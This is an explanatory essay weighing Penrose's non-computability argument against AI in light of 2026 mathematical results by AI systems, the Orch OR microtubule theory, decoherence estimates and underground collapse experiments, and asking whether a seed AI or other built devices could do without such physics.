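Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that no program can prove everything an ideal mathematician could prove given unlimited time and memory. Human-equivalent AI has to do the work of actual people, who make mistakes and have limited time and memory. Most people have never heard of a Gödel sentence, and even a professional logician can spend a whole career without finding one for the system that supposedly describes her own mind.

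Lucas thought that engineers would be able to build a machine to imitate any particular piece of intelligent behavior, but not one that could imitate every piece. He admitted that the question each machine cannot answer is "rather niggling, even trivial". A machine that could do everything people do except prove its own Gödel sentence would be human-equivalent by any sensible test.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related objection to Penrose's argument. Everything a person says and writes in a lifetime is finite, and for any finite output, some program could produce it. Penrose replied that a computer holding a conversation from a list of prepared answers would need an impossibly large list, and that whoever wrote the list would need to understand the subject. That is a good objection to using a list, but the Gödel argument doesn't show that every other program would also be too large.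 Maudlin is right that the argument doesn't rule out a program that behaves like a person for a lifetime.

Penrose thinks the same non-computable understanding underlies ordinary thought, which has practical consequences. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), McCarthy read him as arguing that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. In his 1996 replies, Penrose predicted that a computer with no genuine understanding would usually give itself away under "sensitive enough questioning". He did not believe that a robot controlled by computation could talk as easily and intelligently as the robot MJC does in his story.

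### The mathematics of 2026

Language models can now discuss mathematics easily and do a lot of it. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier and later solved the last problem there that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. But FrontierMath mostly checks final answers, which people already knew.

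Research is a better test of understanding. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not released. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, can't be zero, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of cases. The hypothesis and the conjecture each carry a million-dollar prize. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have hardly had time to read the manuscripts. A Lean check can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

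These results don't refute the Gödel argument, which is consistent with a program finding proofs in a fixed formal system. Every proof that Lean accepts is a proof in Lean's own formal system, which has a Gödel sentence like any other. No list of theorems, however long, could show that a program can prove everything an ideal mathematician could.

But most of what human mathematicians publish also stays within a fixed system, the usual axioms of set theory. Penrose is right that people can go further by trusting those axioms and accepting the Gödel sentence that follows. A program can do this too if its programmers add the statement that the axioms are consistent. Like people, it would then rely on an assumption it can't prove from the original axioms.

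Penrose could reply that the models' understanding comes from the people who wrote the proofs they learned from. He made a similar point to Maudlin about the author of the prepared answers. This may explain how the models got their ability, but it doesn't support the prediction that questioning would reveal their lack of understanding. If a program can use understanding that came from people to prove theorems nobody had proved before, having none of its own is no longer a practical obstacle to doing mathematics.

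The results of 2026 therefore count against the expectation that programs would fail at mathematics because they lack something non-computable. They are much weaker evidence about whether human brains have anything non-computable. Penrose believes brains do, and says his ideas about the physics involved don't depend entirely on Gödel.

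## Non-computable physics in the brain, and what would follow

A computer can predict the motion of a planet or an electric current as closely as its time and memory allow, and biologists usually explain neurons by currents and chemistry. Penrose therefore reasoned that if people can do something no program can do, the brain must use a physical process that nobody has yet described. He suspected that this process lay in a gap in quantum theory. In the early 1990s he began working with Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, who had an idea about where in the brain it might occur.

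### From microtubules to understanding

According to quantum theory, an electron can be in a superposition, a combination of two states, such as being in two places at once. The Schrödinger equation predicts exactly how a superposition changes over time. But anyone who measures where the electron is will find it in one place. Physicists call this change from a superposition to a single state collapse. The standard theory gives the probability of each result and treats which one occurs as random. Physicists disagree about what causes collapse and whether it really happens.

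Penrose proposed that gravity causes it. Hameroff had been studying microtubules since the 1970s. These are hollow tubes of a protein called tubulin that help cells keep their shape, and New Scientist (2024) reports that anesthetics seemed to affect them. In 1996 the two men published a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR ("reduction" is another word for collapse). Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, describe it roughly like this:

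1. Each tubulin molecule has two electrical states, so it can store one binary digit. It can also be in a superposition of both.
2. While neurons are adding up their inputs, tubulins in many of them join in a single quantum state, which carries out a computation.
3. The superposed states put atomic nuclei in slightly different places. Mass curves space-time, so this is also a superposition of two slightly different space-times, which Penrose thinks is unstable.
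4. After a certain time the superposition collapses. This produces a moment of consciousness, and the resulting tubulin states influence whether the neurons fire.
5. The choice of result is not random. It follows "some non-computational new physics".

The average time before the collapse is

τ = ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E measures, as a gravitational energy, how much the two arrangements of mass differ. More mass makes the collapse faster. A single isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years, while a cat would collapse almost instantly.

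Hameroff and Penrose originally proposed a collapse every 25 milliseconds, to match a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second in recordings of conscious brains. This makes E about 4 × 10^-33 joules, a trillionth of the heat energy of a typical molecule in the body. They reply that the two energies don't compete, because E only sets the time of the collapse and does not push anything. They calculated that about 2 × 10^10 tubulins would have to participate. A neuron has about a billion, so if one in a thousand participated, the quantum state would extend over 20,000 neurons.

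Liver cells have microtubules too, so the theory needs to explain why neurons would produce consciousness and liver cells would not. According to the theory, most cells repeatedly take their microtubules apart to divide, whereas neurons don't divide and can keep theirs indefinitely. In the parts of a neuron that receive signals, the microtubules also form short, interconnected pieces that might suit information processing.

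### Quantum is not the same as non-computable

Even if the brain were a quantum computer, a program could still do what it does. Simulating quantum switches with two states each requires one number for every combination of states, so two switches require 4 numbers and n switches require 2^n. For 300 switches, that is about 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real computer could store them, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. It can calculate the probability of every result, then use a source of random numbers to select one.

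If the brain relied on quantum computation, that would therefore be a reason to want quantum hardware, not an exception to premise 2. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, likewise distinguishes a need for quantum computation from Penrose's idea that consciousness goes beyond computation.

Adding gravity does not change this. In the present version of the theory, the moment of collapse is random, as in radioactive decay, and the formula gives only the average time before collapse. Everything non-computable is in step 5, for which Penrose and Hameroff have no equation. They also say noise from the surroundings would completely mask any non-computable influence on the result, so the microtubules would need to be well isolated.

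Non-computable physics is at least conceivable. Robert Walker, a mathematician and programmer who writes for Science 2.0, gives an example based on Chaitin's constant. This number is the probability that a program will eventually stop if you choose its binary digits by tossing a coin. Anyone who knew all the digits of the constant could solve the halting problem. Walker imagines two planets, free of friction and outside influences, whose spin rates have exactly this ratio. An observer could work out one digit after another by counting the planets' rotations. The example shows that a non-computable system can be simple, although real planets don't spin so perfectly.

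An experiment probably couldn't confirm step 5 directly. Every experiment produces a finite list of results, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Physicists might find that collapses in microtubules don't follow the standard probabilities. That would be a major discovery, but a computable law could still explain it. To confirm step 5, they would need a well-tested theory that implies non-computability.

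### How long a quantum state could last in a brain

The theory can fail long before step 5. A superposition is easy to disrupt, because any stray particle that interacts differently with its two states carries away information that distinguishes them. This process, called decoherence, happens quickly in warm, wet environments such as the brain.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions in two places. Collisions would destroy this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, he considered a pulse of electric charge that was in two places along the tube, and used a formula of the form

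τ ∝ a³ × √(mT)/(N × s)

where a is the distance to the nearest disturbing ion, m is its mass, T is the temperature, N is the amount of charge in superposition and s is the distance between the two places. The result was 10^-13 seconds. Speech and thought take a hundredth of a second or longer, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system by a margin of more than ten orders of magnitude.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark had not analyzed their theory. He had set the separation s at 24 nanometers, the width of a microtubule, while Orch OR separates atomic nuclei by only about their own size, some ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They thought that ordered water around the microtubules might extend this to between 10^-2 and 10^-1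 seconds, which would be long enough for a collapse after 25 milliseconds.

They were right that Tegmark had tested a different model. They also noticed that his formula predicts longer-lasting superpositions in a hotter brain, the opposite of what experiments show. But their own estimate came from a modified version of the same formula, and superpositions last long enough only under the most favorable assumptions about water. *Quantum Models of Mind* (Rosa and Faber, 2004) disagreed with parts of both calculations and concluded that Orch OR is not compatible with decoherence, though some other kind of quantum brain might be.

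The theory has changed since. Early versions required tubulin molecules to switch between two shapes. A 2009 conference abstract, *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, questioned whether they could do this quickly and coherently enough. By 2014, Hameroff and Penrose relied on the molecules' electrical or magnetic states instead. They also suggested that two very fast vibrations of nearly equal frequency could produce a slow beat, as two slightly mistuned violins do. Frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would give 40 beats a second, and the quantum state might have to last only 10^-7 seconds.

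This helps with decoherence but worsens another problem, the number of neurons that must share one quantum state. By their formula, a collapse in 10^-7 seconds instead of 25 milliseconds needs 250,000 times as much energy E, and so 250,000 times as many tubulins, or about 5 × 10^15. At a million tubulins per neuron, that is 5 billion neurons.

Recent work suggests that microtubules have some quantum properties. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues studied tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. They calculated that large networks of tryptophan should emit light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance. In the laboratory, separate tubulin molecules re-emitted about 11 percent of the light they absorbed, and complete microtubules about 18 percent. This is evidence about how proteins handle light at room temperature,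 but it doesn't show that microtubules compute anything, and such excitations last no more than billionths of a second. A theoretical model from 2025, which treats the inside of a microtubule as a cavity lined with ordered water, allows quantum states to last about a microsecond, but nobody has measured such a state in a living neuron.

### The search for collapse under a mountain

Lajos Diósi, a Hungarian physicist, arrived at the same formula for the collapse time before Penrose. He also supplied an equation for the collapse itself, which Penrose did not. In Diósi's version, the process constantly jostles every particle a little, which makes charged particles give off radiation. The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the distance over which each particle's mass is spread out. R₀ can't be zero, because the collapse would then be instantaneous. Penrose's approach suggests setting R₀ to the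 spread of the nucleus's position, which is about 0.05 × 10^-10 meters in a cold germanium crystal.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation with a germanium detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. In 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, against 506 expected from known sources. They calculated that collapse would add 1.8 × 10^-29/R₀³ events, with R₀ in meters. The value of R₀ based on Penrose's suggestion would add about 144,000 events, so they could easily rule it out. They concluded that R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10^-10 meters.

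*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the same radiation using a liquid xenon detector built to find dark matter. According to *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), this search tightened the limit by raising the minimum to 4.5 × 10^-10 meters.

A larger R₀ makes collapse slower, so more tubulins have to take part. According to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022), the Gran Sasso limit means that a 25-millisecond collapse in Orch OR would need about 10^23 tubulins if the superposition separates them by the size of an atomic nucleus. The whole brain has only about 10^20. If the separation is the size of a whole tubulin molecule, 10^12 would be enough, but that distance is much closer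 to the one Tegmark assumed, which made his estimate so short.

These results don't refute Penrose, because he never accepted Diósi's equation. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, points out that nobody had advocated the version of Orch OR that the measurements exclude. Penrose thinks a collapse acts backwards in time, so the particle was always fairly well located and never gets a sudden jolt. He has no exact mathematics for this, so radiation detectors can't rule it out, but it is also hard to test in any other way. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, agree that their experiments did not test Penrose's formula.

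To test it directly, physicists would have to put something fairly heavy in two places at once and see how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and others proposed doing this with a tiny mirror of about 10^-12 kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. The technology is not yet good enough. A successful test would show that gravity causes collapse in mirrors, but would leave open whether it happens in brains and whether the result is computable.

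### Microtubules and consciousness

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland published a detailed critique of the proposal in 1995. They complained that it was a series of mere possibilities, each depending on the one before. The probability that the whole series is right falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the five steps above had an even chance of being right, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are right would be 1 in 32.

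They also pointed out that gout patients who take colchicine, a drug that breaks down microtubules, don't lose consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff replied that little colchicine gets into the brain, and that the microtubules in neurons are unusually stable.

In 2024 Michael Wiest of Wellesley College and his colleagues tried roughly the opposite experiment. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that does reach the brain and makes microtubules more stable, and then the anesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns a rat right side up. This is some evidence that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. But neurons also use microtubules to move supplies around, so the drug could affect anesthesia in ways unrelated to quantum states. The experiment is relevant to consciousness only to the extent that the reflex is a good sign of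 it, and it doesn't test whether the brain's physics is computable.

Even good evidence for quantum states in microtubules would leave a lot to explain. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) finds a large gap between the physics of microtubules and abilities such as perception and self-awareness. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that an agent has to copy its model of the world to deliberate. Unknown quantum states cannot be copied, so a purely quantum agent could not deliberate unless it stored its model in a form it could copy. Orch OR could avoid this problem by assigning agency to the brain's classical parts and only consciousness to the quantum ones, but it would then have to explain how understanding depends on both.

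None of the experiments so far tests whether anything in the brain is non-computable. The main argument for non-computability is still the one from Gödel, which has the weaknesses already described. But Penrose could be right, which raises the question of how much difference that would make to AI.

### Could a program come close enough?

If understanding is non-computable, a program might still imitate it well enough to do people's work. Maudlin argues that for any finite output, some program could produce it, so such imitation is certainly possible in principle for any finite task.

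Chaitin's constant shows how useless such a guarantee can be. Suppose the constant begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. We run all programs side by side, and each time one with n digits stops, we add 1/2^n to a total. Eventually the total reaches 5/8. If a three-digit program stopped after that, it would add 1/8 and push the total above the constant, so every three-digit program still running will run for ever.

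Similarly, the first thousand digits of the constant would be enough to determine whether each program of up to a thousand digits halts. A fairly short program can therefore do this finite but enormous task. But there is no general method for finding the digits, and the program would take unimaginably long to run. If human understanding were like this, a program for it would be as impractical as one that plays perfect chess.

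Most intellectual work probably doesn't require non-computable abilities. Accountants and engineers don't solve arbitrary cases of the halting problem, and if non-computable physics affects their neurons only slightly, random numbers might replace it with little loss. Walker, who finds Penrose convincing, admits that the argument doesn't establish how long a program could pass for human. He guessed that no program would ever fool an alert questioner for an hour, and perhaps not even for five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, they took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Walker's five-minute guess was too pessimistic, though passing for an hour is harder.

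Even if Hameroff and Penrose are wrong about non-computable physics, microtubules could make the brain much harder to emulate. If each of a neuron's billion tubulins switches ten million times a second, as they imagine, and every switch matters, a brain performs about 10^27 operations a second. That is ten billion times Bostrom's estimate, and it excludes the computation needed to simulate quantum states. There is no good evidence, however, that tubulins compute anything.

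### Could a seed AI do without it?

A program that rewrites itself is still a program. Walker notes that a Turing machine can run the original program, make each change it specifies, and continue with the new version. So if understanding is non-computable, no seed AI on an ordinary computer could acquire it by self-improvement.

A seed AI might not need understanding in Penrose's sense, the ability to see that something must be true, for most of its design work. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve have already done useful design work by testing each change, which did not require seeing that the change had to be an improvement.

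The reply fails if some essential part of AI design does need them. The most likely part is judging what to investigate and when to give up, which the agents in Kirgis and Kapoor's experiment did badly. If they did badly because they lacked non-computable understanding, better training would never fix the problem, and people would have to keep making those judgments. But inexperience is a simpler explanation, since human beginners also drop good ideas too soon, even though their brains have the right physics by Penrose's account.

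A seed AI might even help build a machine with the ability that the AI itself lacks. A machine's design is a finite document, and its author need not share the machine's abilities, just as an engineer can design a source of random numbers without behaving randomly.

### Could builders use the same physics?

Penrose allows that people might one day build a device that uses the same non-computable process as the brain, though it would not be a computer in the present sense. This would be enough for the weaker form of premise 2.

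Nobody knows how to design one, because the physical law it would have to use is unknown. Even the quantum part is far beyond current engineering. Donadi and colleagues mention an experiment that put about 10^16 carbon atoms into a collective superposition, which is more mass than Orch OR needs. But the superposition lasted only about 10^-12 seconds, and the original theory requires one to last 25 billion times as long at body temperature.

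Using living neurons would avoid the design problem, since by Penrose's account they already contain the process, but containing it is evidently not enough. DishBrain's cultures had roughly fifty times as many cells as the 20,000 neurons that the theory originally required for a conscious moment, and they got only slightly better at Pong. Penrose and Hameroff would presumably say that the cells lacked the "orchestration" a brain provides. Builders would then still have to work out how to organize neurons into something like a brain.

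Walker expects that if Penrose is right, strong AI (by which he means AI that really understands) will come from artificial cells, genetic engineering or slime molds, not from programming. Such an AI would start out as helpless as a baby, and someone would have to raise it. It would have no program to edit, and probably no one could copy it with its memories intact. He therefore thinks it unlikely, and perhaps impossible, that AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond human level.

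This is reasonable for an AI made of living tissue. It is less convincing for an artificial device, since its builders could at least copy the design and improve the next one. Walker's conclusion also depends on ordinary programs never becoming good enough to speed up AI research by themselves. If understanding is non-computable, that would limit what such programs could do, but nobody has shown that the limit is low enough to stop them from improving quickly.
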